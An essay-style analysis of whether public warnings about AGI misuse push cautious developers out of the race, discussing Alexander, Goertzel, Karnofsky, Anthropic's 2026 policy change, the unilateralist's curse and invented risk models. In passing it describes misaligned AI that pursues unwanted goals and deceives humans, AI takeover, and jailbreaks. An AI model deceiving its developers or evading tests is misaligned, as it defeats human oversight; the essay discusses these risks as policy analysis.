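# Can warnings about AI misuse leave the first AGI to incautious developers?

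## The argument and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many who expect such a system warn that somebody will misuse it. For example, a terrorist might have it design a weapon, or a ruler might use it to seize power. Some argue that these warnings do harm because careful developers are the most likely to heed them. If those developers slow down or quit, the first AGI will come from developers who ignored the warnings and who also take less care to prevent accidents, in which a system causes harm by doing something nobody intended.

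Put in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Warnings about misuse reach developers.
2. The warnings deter some of them from building AGI.
3. The developers they deter take more care against accidents than those who stay.
4. Others fill the gap, so somebody still builds AGI.
5. Who builds the first AGI strongly affects how safe it is.
6. The resulting harm outweighs what the warning gains in delay, added care and less misuse.

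The first three premises together describe a selection effect, in which warnings change who builds AGI rather than how any one developer behaves. Premises 4 and 5 imply that this change is dangerous. But all five together show only that a warning has a downside. The practical conclusion, that people should warn less or not at all, also requires premise 6.

Few published texts state the whole argument, so the list is a reconstruction. The oldest parts of the argument come from a dispute about other technologies. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single atoms) threatened to make humans an endangered species, and he wanted researchers to relinquish the most dangerous work. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle answered in an interview, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, that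 if 99.99 percent of people obey a call to stand back, the 0.01 percent who ignore it will develop the technology. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied similarly that abandoning broad fields would drive them underground and leave "less stable, less responsible practitioners" with a monopoly on deadly expertise. For AI, the most compact version is a short reader's email in Marginal Revolution's *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)* (2023). The reader, Ben R., feared that a stigma on AI work would discourage prosocial and thoughtful people and leave the field to malevolent actors.

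These arguments differ slightly from the one about misuse warnings. Merkle and Kurzweil were answering a proposal to abandon whole fields, and Ben R. objected to stigma from any source. A warning that people may misuse AI is milder. Someone can give it without asking anyone to stop, so the claim that it makes some developers stop (premise 2) needs its own support.

### Who hears a warning, and what a developer may do

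In this argument, a warning is a statement, made in public or within the AI community, that people may misuse AI, and it is intended to change what hearers do. Premises 1 and 2 concern developers, meaning the companies and the people who run them. But employees who hear the warning can also leave, and potential recruits can decide not to join, while the company continues at full speed with other people. Ben R.'s email is about staff, and so is *Devil's Advocate*, a forum essay that encourages thoughtful people to consider joining the strongest AI teams. A selection effect can therefore happen inside a company without any company dropping out, and the two cases need separate evidence.

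The public also hears warnings, and its disapproval may be what creates the stigma. Governments hear them too, and can impose a limit that binds every developer. Wherever that limit holds, nobody is free to fill the gap. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) want governments to keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters and to punish misuse under criminal law. A warning can lead to measures like these without any careful developer quitting. The last audience is would-be abusers, some of whom may learn from a warning what AI could do for them.

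Warnings can also affect developers through funding. Yampolskiy (2021) recounts in *AI Risk Skepticism* that senior researchers worried about how a paper on deliberately malevolent AI would affect the development and funding of AI research, and contacted its authors. Frightened funders may well withhold money from careful and careless developers alike. In that case fewer people build AGI, but the proportion who are careful stays the same, so there is no selection effect.

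A public speaker can seldom limit a warning to one audience. Premise 6 therefore has to include the warning's effects on every audience it reaches, although premises 1 to 3 cover only its effects on developers and their staff.

A developer that is swayed by a warning has several options, including quitting and slowing down. Quitting fits the argument best. A developer that slows down may still build AGI, only later and perhaps after a rival. How much that matters depends on how close the rivals are.

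A developer can also keep its speed and restrict access to the finished system. Guest and colleagues recommend steps of this kind, including limits on the open release of the most powerful models and strong security around model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that does this loses customers more than time, so it keeps its place and no selection effect follows. Kurzweil's own proposal was similar. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous designs but keep working in the field. His example was a guideline against building things that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also described a design of Merkle's in which self-copying machines would have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server.

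Restricting access protects only against outsiders. A developer can still misuse a system that faithfully obeys it, which Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. Restricted access will probably appeal to people who mainly fear terrorists, but those who mainly fear a dictator may find it the worst of the options, since it leaves a very powerful tool with very few people.

The fourth option is to speed up, to get AGI before someone worse does. Merkle's thinking about nanotechnology suggests this response. In a passage that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum*, he wrote that deliberate abuse "is best prevented by measures based on a clear understanding of that technology", and he expected nanotechnology itself to help identify and block attacks. For anyone who reasons like this, a convincing warning of misuse is a reason to work harder on the technology. So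 premise 2 is true of developers who quit or slow down and false of those who restrict access or speed up, even though the warning has influenced all of them.

### Misuse, accident and premise 3

Guest and colleagues give an example of each kind of harm. For misuse, they imagine a user who asks a chatbot how to build a bioweapon. If the chatbot helps, it has done what the user asked, and the harm comes from the user's purpose. For accident, they describe a system that, without anyone asking it to, pursues goals no person would want and tries to deceive humans to reach them. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Guest and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended.

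The two words don't cover everything that could go wrong. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) defines both narrowly and adds structural risks, which AI systems pose to society without a technical failure or direct misapplication. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes a plain case of misuse, in which bad actors use AI to turn democracies authoritarian, and a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and nobody can point to one cause.

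Preventing accidents can also make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a would-be dictator needs an AGI that follows orders and could not use one that nobody controls. They think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, but that many current techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) allows that the two risks may be anti-correlated, so that learning that a takeover by misaligned AGI is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more probable. But Guest and colleagues note that a system more closely aligned to its developer is also more likely to refuse an outsider's request for a bioweapon.

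Caution about accidents and worry about misuse are therefore separate traits, and premise 3 links them without justification. A cautious developer is one that gives up speed or profit to lower the chance of an accident. One company's founder might worry a great deal about dictators but think that an AGI will be easy to control, so the company does little safety testing. Another company might spend months checking that its systems do what it intends, but regard criminal users as a matter for the police. A warning about misuse would alarm the careless company, while the careful one would keep working, which is the reverse of what premise 3 requires.

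Some people weigh the two dangers separately. OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond" named both misuse and drastic accidents as serious risks of AGI. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, a line-by-line response, agrees with that passage but adds that accident risk is far greater than misuse risk. A developer who shares that view could be extremely cautious and still give little weight to warnings about terrorists.

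Older versions of the argument need almost no separate support for premise 3, because they treat good character as a single trait. Merkle's word for it was "responsible", Ben R.'s were "prosocial" and "thoughtful", and *Devil's Advocate* adds "conscientious". If a single virtue makes people heed every sort of warning and also makes them careful engineers, any warning will select against careful engineers. That might be roughly true of people, but the argument about misuse needs a link between two specific traits, heeding warnings about misuse and being a careful engineer.

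*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (So8res, 2022) comes closest to claiming directly that they go together. Nate Soares, who writes on AI alignment and uses the forum handle So8res, holds that people who are willing and able to defuse the danger of a small group deciding everyone's future also tend to be willing and able to prevent a catastrophe. This would support premise 3 but not premise 2, because Soares expressly rejects the conclusion that nobody should do anything. The people he describes see the danger of concentrated power, plan around it, and keep working.

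Suppose there are ten developers, five cautious and five incautious, and a warning about misuse makes four of them quit. If three of the four are cautious, two cautious and four incautious developers remain, so the cautious share falls from a half to a third. If two of the four are cautious, the share stays the same. If only one is, the share rises to two thirds, and the warning improves the field. Premise 3 is the claim that the real world resembles the first case.

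### From a change of builder to a net harm

Whether others fill the gap (premise 4) depends on how many capable people a field has. According to *Devil's Advocate*, warning some people off slows a field down if people with the right background are scarce, and may stop progress altogether if the field falls below a critical mass of contributors. Only a field that already has a critical mass carries on regardless, with a less conscientious workforce. The essay's author thinks machine learning has reached that point. Merkle's arithmetic doesn't account for the skill and money that 0.01 percent of a field would need to finish the job.

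Premise 5 requires that care make a real difference to the outcome. It fails if AGI is safe in anybody's hands or a disaster in anybody's hands. *Devil's Advocate* concedes the second point, saying that if a company is doomed by the way it proceeds, adding conscientious people to it changes nothing. According to a blunter reply to the essay, thoughtfulness and conscientiousness have no bearing on anyone's ability to produce aligned AI and affect only whether a person is willing to refrain from building it. Soares is talking about whose values end up governing the future when he says that if developers do the job correctly it shouldn't matter who does it, so he isn't denying premise 5. He is very pessimistic about whether developers will manage to control an AGI at all, and care could still matter a great deal there.

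The same ten developers can illustrate premise 6. Suppose each remaining developer is equally likely to build the first AGI, and the chance that it ends in a catastrophic accident is 6 percent if the developer is cautious and 12 percent if not. The overall risk is 9 percent before the warning and 10 percent after three cautious developers and one incautious developer quit. Plausible gains could offset that one-point increase. If shame over the warning makes the four remaining incautious developers slightly more careful, lowering their figure from 12 to 10.5 percent, the overall risk returns to 9 percent. A fall of more than one point in the chance of some equally terrible misuse would also outweigh the increase. A wider gap in risk between cautious and incautious developers would make the increase larger and the argument stronger.

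Timing makes it harder to weigh a warning's benefits against its harms. *Against racing to AGI* stresses that catastrophic misuse can happen long after the first AGI exists, for instance when the people in charge or the institutions around them change. A warning that prompts a government to prepare may therefore still help decades after the first AGI is built, whereas the selection effect does most of its harm early on.

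Three rival views conflict with either premise 2 or premise 6. Some people think fear of misuse makes cautious developers speed up, so premise 2 has the direction of the effect wrong. Others think warnings make development safer. They can accept that a few careful developers leave, but they reject premise 6. A third group thinks warnings change little. They also reject premise 2, because they think developers hear the warning and go on much as before.

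## The view that warnings drive out cautious developers

Nobody seems to have published this view about misuse warnings in particular. Its best-known proponents were usually objecting to warnings that AI will escape human control or to campaigns against AI companies.

Scott Alexander gave the most developed version of this argument in August 2022, in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Readers kept asking him why people who fear AI don't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered partly with the companies' history. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, and a group of safety researchers left OpenAI to start Anthropic as a more careful alternative. The leading companies were therefore also the ones most exposed to arguments about safety.

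Alexander wrote that a campaign to shame AI companies "would disproportionately harm the companies most capable of feeling shame", by which he meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their managers might slow down out of conviction, or their employees might complain and quit. Either way, the lead would pass to the companies just behind, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. He later added a third option, China in 2048, because American regulation doesn't bind China. The argument for OpenAI was that it would probably try whatever alignment measures researchers had by 2040, even half-baked ones that took time and money.

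Alexander admitted that he had made the dates up. If the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, he wrote, thirty more years might change alignment research so much that even sceptics would pay attention. The argument therefore depends on how much later the careless developer would arrive and how much less careful it would be, and he estimated neither. It also depends on the careful companies being in the lead, because shutting down a careful company in tenth place would hardly affect who builds AGI first.

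Some of his objections to a campaign don't depend on who builds AGI, and could apply even if nobody slowed down or quit. AI companies might stop funding safety teams and giving them access to the latest models. Researchers outside the companies might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Alexander also did not conclude that people should keep quiet. He was willing to accept a rule allowing only three big companies to research AGI, and only slowly, although he hated the idea as "sort of" a libertarian. His main worry about such rules was China. When he told AI policy people that a deal with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he granted the point. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* restates his objection as a fear of losing an arms race.

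### From warnings about extinction to warnings about misuse

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a similar argument in a harsher tone. He wrote *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* in reply to a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligence would kill everyone. He fears that such warnings will drive development underground to "the least scrupulous actors", and that a message of doom "cedes the field to those who don't care about safety at all". One reader objected that the book's claim covers only AI built with something like current methods, and so doesn't rule out beneficial AGI.

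Goertzel and Alexander agree on the mechanism but disagree about who the good developers are. Goertzel also fears that alarm will produce regulation that hands control to a small elite, which is close to the arrangement Alexander would tolerate. Goertzel thinks AGI is safer when thousands or millions of people contribute to it and govern it, and he is building decentralised platforms for that reason. If he is right, a warning that drove people out of the biggest companies and into open projects would make AGI safer.

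Goertzel's own career is some evidence against premise 2, that warnings deter developers. Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel took the subject seriously enough to become head of research at Yudkowsky's institute for a time, but he is still building AGI.

Yudkowsky himself has had doubts about frightening the public. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of a chat from September 2021, an anonymous participant asked whether public fear could usefully make all AI projects harder. Yudkowsky didn't want to dismiss the idea, but he thought the public might not react in the way its advocates hoped. A participant pointed out that public hostility to the genetic modification of humans had probably slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky believed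 the hostility had driven the research into other countries, which is a selection effect between countries. Both can be true, and the disagreement is then about whether the delay was worth moving the research abroad.

These people all discuss warnings about accidents or extinction, or general hostility to the field. For those warnings, premise 3 (that the people deterred are the more careful ones) follows almost automatically, because a developer that slows down for fear of an accident is cautious by definition. Fear of misuse doesn't imply caution in the same way, so premise 3 needs another reason when the warnings are about misuse.

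Alexander's essay suggests that warnings could drive out careful developers because of who reads them, rather than because those developers have better character. The three companies it discusses took safety arguments seriously because their staff mixed with the people making those arguments. A misuse warning that circulates in the same community would also reach those companies first, and careless developers might never read it. This explanation fits a forum post much better than a newspaper front page, which careless developers would see too.

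*Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns a narrow audience, software engineers, that joining a leading AI company to assist its research would very probably be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". The warning concerns loss of control, and it extends to engineers who plan to do only safety research there. If engineers heed it, the companies lose some of the applicants who care most about accidents. Ben R., the reader whose email Marginal Revolution printed, had this kind of loss in mind when he wrote that the field must maintain its ratio of good people.

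In an older version of the argument, published in Communications of the ACM, Kurzweil gave terrorists as his example of the people who would keep the expertise after everyone else abandoned a technology. Warnings would then make misuse more likely, because they would leave the technology to the people they were about. This is a more direct objection to misuse warnings than the argument about accidents, but it requires terrorists to be able to build the technology unaided. Kurzweil was writing about nanotechnology, which he described as the work of a myriad of projects with diverse goals.

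By contrast, *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* specifically addresses fear of misuse and predicts that a worried developer will race.

### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

Anthropic, a leading AI company, has used similar reasoning to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

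Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. In it, Anthropic explains that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

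In an appendix, the company still makes two promises to delay in some circumstances. Both concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into a single year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
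- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until its own safety matches theirs.

That leaves out a close race against at least one careless rival, the situation that worries people who hold the selection view. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised on 8 July, still had the appendix in its contents. A critic in the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and argued that the company could have written the condition into the original if it had always intended it.

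Competition was a prominent reason for the change, but not the only one. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said when it announced the change that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

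This shows that people running a leading company believe premises 4 and 5 of the selection view, that others would carry on and that it matters who they are. It is weaker evidence that the premises are true, because Anthropic was making a prediction that suits a company that earns money by staying in the race. Anthropic was also explaining why it would not bind itself to pause, and no outsider warning about misuse had asked it to do so.

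Anthropic's record on misuse is more of a problem for premise 2. Its main safeguards against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons are classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The company activated these and related protections in May 2025, and it says the burden on its operations was reasonable. Its new policy keeps them in place whatever competitors do. So a developer that took misuse seriously for years responded with filters and stayed in the field. This may get harder. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible", so a developer that insisted on such security before going further would have to stop.

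The selection argument is also somewhat self-defeating. A cautious developer that believes it has a reason to keep going after a warning that would otherwise have made it stop. Anthropic did keep going, but the same belief gave it a reason to weaken a promise about safety. A cautious developer that stays in the race by taking less care can do as much damage as an incautious one that replaces it.

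People who accept the argument often ask for a limit that binds every developer at once. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own, and are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

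*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* reaches the same remedy through an unusual argument. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Its author argues that new safety findings are optional where no law enforces them, so cautious companies adopt them and slow down while reckless companies don't. The author adds that more capable companies attract more investment and build better tools for improving their own systems, so a small gap grows. The author calls the premise that cautious companies develop more slowly perhaps the weakest, and concedes that the top companies currently have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety. This suggests that caution has so far slowed the leaders little. The essay recommends spending more on lobbying and policy work, which would mean more warnings, though aimed at governments.

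### The unilateralist's curse

The selection effect is easy to confuse with another, better-known argument that the wrong person may end up acting. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate how much good the step would do, and some estimates are too high. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. In one of their examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one goes ahead even though the other nineteen decide against it.

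The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues put this in a simple model. The step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N people sees V plus a random error and acts if the total looks positive. If p is the chance that one person wrongly sees a harmful step as good, the chance that at least one of them does so is

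1 − (1 − p)^N

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, one person takes the harmful step about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. The risk rises with each added person even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

The curse differs from the selection effect in two ways. Bostrom and colleagues assume the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it, whereas the selection argument is entirely about who builds AGI. They also assume everyone is altruistic, so the person who acts is mistaken, while in the selection argument the developers who remain may understand the danger and not care.

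The two arguments can also lead to different conclusions about the same warning. In the curse model's five-person case, a warning about AGI that lowers everyone's estimate by one unit cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 58 to 11 percent. A warning that persuades everyone except the most optimistic person does no good in that model, because that person's estimate determines whether anybody goes ahead. In the selection argument, the same warning does harm, because it removes people who would have built AGI more safely.

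They complement each other, though. The curse helps to explain premise 4, since the more developers there are, the likelier it is that at least one will think AGI worth building. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the 2021 chat, where he expected that even if the first three groups with a dangerous system chose not to run it at full power, the fourth would. And if the developers who are most optimistic about AGI also spend the least on safety, the developer most likely to go ahead under the curse is also the kind of incautious developer described in the selection argument.

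The unilateralist's curse also applies when a plan needs everyone's cooperation, because any one member of the group can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused. Merkle's objection to relinquishment, as the Foresight Institute quoted it, is similar, in that a few holdouts are enough to defeat the plan. The objection is right if all that matters is whether anyone ever builds the technology. If delay has some value, an incomplete withdrawal still achieves something.

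As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people act alone less often than their own judgement suggests. A group can vote, or each member can demand a larger margin of apparent benefit before acting. In one version of their model, the best margin is 0.54 units for two people and one unit for four. They also note a selection effect in voting. Some people lack the means to act only because they decided long ago that acting was a bad idea. A vote restricted to those who can act excludes these people and so is biased towards acting, as a vote among today's AI developers would be.

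Publishing a warning can also be a unilateral act. If misuse warnings do more harm than good, whoever most overestimates their value will publish one anyway. Bostrom and colleagues admit, however, that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this admission as a reason to doubt that the curse does much harm.

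### A worked example

The following example is not from any of the works above, and its numbers are invented. In it, developers can slow down by any amount, whereas the ten developers in the earlier case either quit or carried on. It also shows how long AGI takes to arrive, which the earlier case did not.

Suppose several developers are working towards AGI. Developer i has a constant chance per year, L_i, of building it, and if it does so first, the probability of a catastrophic accident is a_i. The chance that developer i is first equals L_i divided by the sum of all the developers' L_i. Before any warning, the accident risk of the first AGI is therefore the average of the a_i weighted by the L_i, written mean(a).

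Now a warning cuts each developer's rate by a fraction d_i. A developer that ignores the warning has d = 0, and one that quits has d = 1. The new rates are L_i(1 − d_i). Averaging a_i with these new weights gives

new risk = [mean(a) − mean(d × a)] / [1 − mean(d)]

and, since mean(d × a) equals mean(d) × mean(a) + Cov(d, a), this becomes

new risk = mean(a) − Cov(d, a) / [1 − mean(d)]

All the averages use the original rates as weights. The covariance, Cov(d, a), is negative when the developers that slow down most are the safer ones. The risk therefore rises exactly when the deterred developers are safer than average, which is premise 3 in mathematical form.

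Suppose two cautious developers each have an accident probability of 10 percent, two incautious ones each have 40 percent, and all four reach AGI at a rate of 0.1 a year. The risk is then 25 percent, and the total rate is 0.4 a year, so the expected wait for AGI is 2.5 years. If a warning makes the cautious pair halve their rate, the average cut across the four is 0.25, and the covariance between cut and accident probability is −0.0375. The risk rises to 0.25 + 0.0375/0.75, or 30 percent, and the expected wait grows to 3.3 years.

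| What happens | Accident risk of the first AGI | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 25% | 2.5 years |
| Cautious pair halve their rate | 30% | 3.3 years |
| Cautious pair quit | 40% | 5 years |
| One developer of each kind halves its rate | 25% | 3.3 years |
| Incautious pair halve their rate | 20% | 3.3 years |
| All four halve their rate | 25% | 5 years |
| Cautious pair keep their speed but become twice as accident-prone | 30% | 2.5 years |

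If worry about misuse is unrelated to care about accidents, the fourth row is the most likely outcome, and the warning adds ten months to the wait without raising the accident risk. If every developer obeys a common rule to go at half speed, the wait doubles and the risk doesn't rise. The last row shows the danger in Anthropic's reasoning. A cautious developer that refuses to slow down can raise the risk just as much as one that slows down, if keeping up with its rivals makes it careless enough.

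The five-point rise in the second row isn't hard to cancel. If the warning also makes every developer one sixth safer, the risk returns to 25 percent. The rise would also be smaller if the figure for the incautious pair were 12 percent instead of 40, since the overall risk would then go from 11 percent to only 11.3.

### What the example leaves out

The table covers only accidents. The warning would offset the extra risk in the second row only if it made some equally terrible misuse more than five percentage points less likely. Guards against terrorists might achieve that. But if Kurzweil is right about which developers remain, misuse would become more likely and the total risk would be higher than the table shows.

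The example also leaves out any benefit from the added time. Suppose safety research steadily lowers every developer's accident probability while the race goes on. For the extra ten months to cancel the selection effect, that probability would have to fall very fast, by about 45 percent a year. The overall risk would then be 10 percent with or without the warning. If the probability fell by 10 percent a year instead, the warning would raise the overall risk from about 20 to 22 percent. Short delays do little to offset the selection effect in this model, because some developer may well succeed in the first year or two, before the research has had much time to help.

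The effect of a warning also depends on who does the safety research. *We can prevent progress* argues that slowing AI is valuable only if safety work does not slow down with it, and that government red tape would probably slow safety work the most. If cautious developers do most of that work, as Anthropic's policy implies, a warning that shrinks them also slows safety research. A cautious developer that moved its engineers from building larger models to studying existing ones would speed it up.

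In the table, the incautious developers continue at their old speed, but they might speed up by hiring the people who quit or winning the customers whom the cautious companies lose. If they made up all the lost speed, the risk would be 32.5 percent and AGI would come no later than before. *Risk of AI deceleration* predicts a similar outcome, in which restraint changes where progress happens and who controls it but not how fast it goes. At the other extreme, if newcomers as careful as the developers who slowed down filled the gap, the risk would stay at 25 percent. Rivals may also adjust their own speed and care when one developer holds back, which formal race models are designed to represent.

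The example's constant rates leave out the effect of a lead, because any developer can be first at any moment. Real developers may know roughly where they stand, and one that is three years ahead can spend two years on safety and still be first. This is why Anthropic can promise to delay while it has a significant lead. A warning that slows a clear leader a little may therefore have no selection effect, but in a close race the same warning could let a careless rival win. If a small lead attracts money and grows, a developer that slows down even briefly could lose its place permanently.

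Finally, the calculation covers only the first AGI. Asya Bergal, writing for AI Impacts, observed that small teams follow close behind the large organisations and reproduce their results with far fewer resources. This supports premise 4, because somebody is usually ready to replace a developer who leaves. But she also worried that a safe AGI might come first and be unable to protect anyone against unsafe ones built soon afterwards. In that case, keeping cautious developers in front would achieve little, so driving them out would do less harm.

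## The view that fear of misuse makes cautious developers speed up

Suppose the head of a careful AI company reads a convincing warning that whoever controls the first AGI could rule everyone else. Quitting would not reduce that danger. If she believes she would use the power better than her rivals would, the warning gives her a reason to build AGI before they do.

People who hold this view agree that misuse warnings can backfire, but they think the warnings make cautious developers hurry rather than leave the race, and that hurrying makes accidents more likely. To react this way, a developer must believe both that misuse is the main danger and that it is the most ethical of the organisations that could plausibly build AGI. It need not secretly want power. A developer that trusts its closest rival as much as itself has no such reason to race, however much it fears terrorists or dictators.

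### From fear to speed

The simplest reason to hurry is that AGI would give its owner unprecedented control over everyone else. If the owner has bad intentions, others may never be able to take that control back, and an authoritarian government could make its rule permanent. A company might fear this from another company's chief executive, or a country from another country.

Fear of terrorists and criminals gives cautious developers a different reason to speed up. Widely available weak AGIs might let many people make bioweapons or launch massive cyberattacks before anyone has a system strong enough to stop them. A company that considers itself responsible could try to shorten this period by building a "defensive AGI" to protect the world through deterrence and surveillance. This plan is in tension with the fear of dictators, because a dictator would also want a system that can watch and deter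 everyone. Its safety therefore depends on the people who run it.

The last reason is that it is hard to prevent jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Every public release therefore gives abusers an opportunity. A developer worried about this would release only as much as it needs to raise money, and would do its research in private as fast as possible. Such a company could look restrained from outside because it would have few products and strict filters.

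Speed makes it harder to prevent accidents than to prevent misuse. A developer can limit misuse by controlling who has access, but restricting outsiders doesn't help if the system itself pursues the wrong goals. Developers in a hurry will tend to fix bad behaviour with the quickest patch that works, such as a little extra training. They will have less time to find out what is going on inside a model, which matters most if the model might be deceiving them. They may also cut short the tests meant to catch deception. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

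Concerns about misuse and accidents conflict almost entirely over speed. Audits, licences, controls on computing power, keeping model weights private and making models harder to jailbreak all help against both. So a misuse warning that leads to these measures without making anyone hurry also helps against both.

This argument tends to leave out that hurrying can also lower the risk, by making cautious developers more likely to finish first. In the previous section's invented example, the first AGI carried a 25 percent accident risk before any warning. If only the cautious pair double their speed and they stay just as careful, the risk falls to 20 percent. It rises above 25 percent only if hurrying raises their own accident probability from 10 percent to more than 17.5 percent. But if their accident probability reaches 17.5 percent and the incautious pair double their speed in response, the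 overall risk is about 29 percent and the expected wait for AGI falls from 30 months to 15. So the harm from hurrying depends on how much less careful the cautious developers become and on whether their rivals speed up too.

### Why it is hard to talk a racer out of it

One answer is to persuade developers that the race is suicidal. If nobody knows how to align an AGI and any AGI would kill everyone, it makes no difference who wins, and fear of a dictator is no reason to hurry.

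The risk of catastrophe will stop developers from racing only if they think it is close to certain. Suppose the true chance is 50 percent. One developer's haste adds much less than that, because in most of the bad cases somebody else would have caused the disaster anyway. The developer may also believe the chance is 10 percent. It could then conclude that racing adds about 0.03 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe for every 1 percent it gains in its share of the future. That share can mean profit or fewer opportunities for others to misuse the most advanced systems. A developer terrified of a rival will probably accept that added risk.

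Speeding up is worse for everyone together than for a single developer. If ten developers each speed up in the hope of gaining 10 percent, and each adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, the total risk rises by about 3 percentage points. Their gains largely cancel out because they are competing for the same future.

Governments and the public are easier to convince than developers because they only have to decide that a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover, or perhaps even 1 percent, is more than a private company may impose on them. They don't have to believe that the race is suicidal. This is another argument for a common rule, and it doesn't depend on changing any developer's estimate of the danger.

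### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky describes a broader version of the same disagreement in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. In his "competition" frame, the important question is which country, company or person gets transformative AI first. In his "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing it too fast or recklessly, whoever does so. People in the competition frame often want to speed up the developers they trust, which people in the caution frame see as one of the main things to avoid.

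Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but expects people to overrate competition. He thinks they get more excited about helping the good side win than about avoiding an impersonal disaster, and that they are overconfident about who the good side is. Competition also offers lucrative and interesting work, and falling behind someone frightening is easier to imagine than an AI with the wrong goals.

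Fear of a dictator can also be a reason to oppose a race rather than adopt the competition frame. Karnofsky's second-worst outcome, after misaligned AI, is a world in which rival groups with advanced AI expand or fight as fast as they can, and he thinks this could lead to permanent rule by one person. He also allows that a cautious person might want haste now so that one country gains a clear lead and can take its time later.

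In Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky imagines trying to warn a friend that AI could be enormously powerful, and dangerous if built carelessly. The friend takes in only the part about power and sets out to make sure the right people build it first. Karnofsky writes that he has seen this happen in several significant cases, but he gives no examples, so nobody else can check them. He worries most about governments, especially national security officials, because he thinks they care a great deal about staying ahead of other countries and much less about dangers to the whole world.

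He doesn't conclude that people should stay silent, and he disagrees that raising awareness has so far done more harm than good. He would rather people explain how an AI could turn on its builders, since that gives the builders themselves a reason to slow down. He has mixed feelings about spreading warnings that don't explain how AI is dangerous, or that stress only the dangers that are easy to understand. Most misuse warnings would fall into this group. A terrorist with a bioweapon is easy to understand, and the example implies that AI is powerful but not that it threatens a well-meaning developer.

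### How alignment changes the stakes

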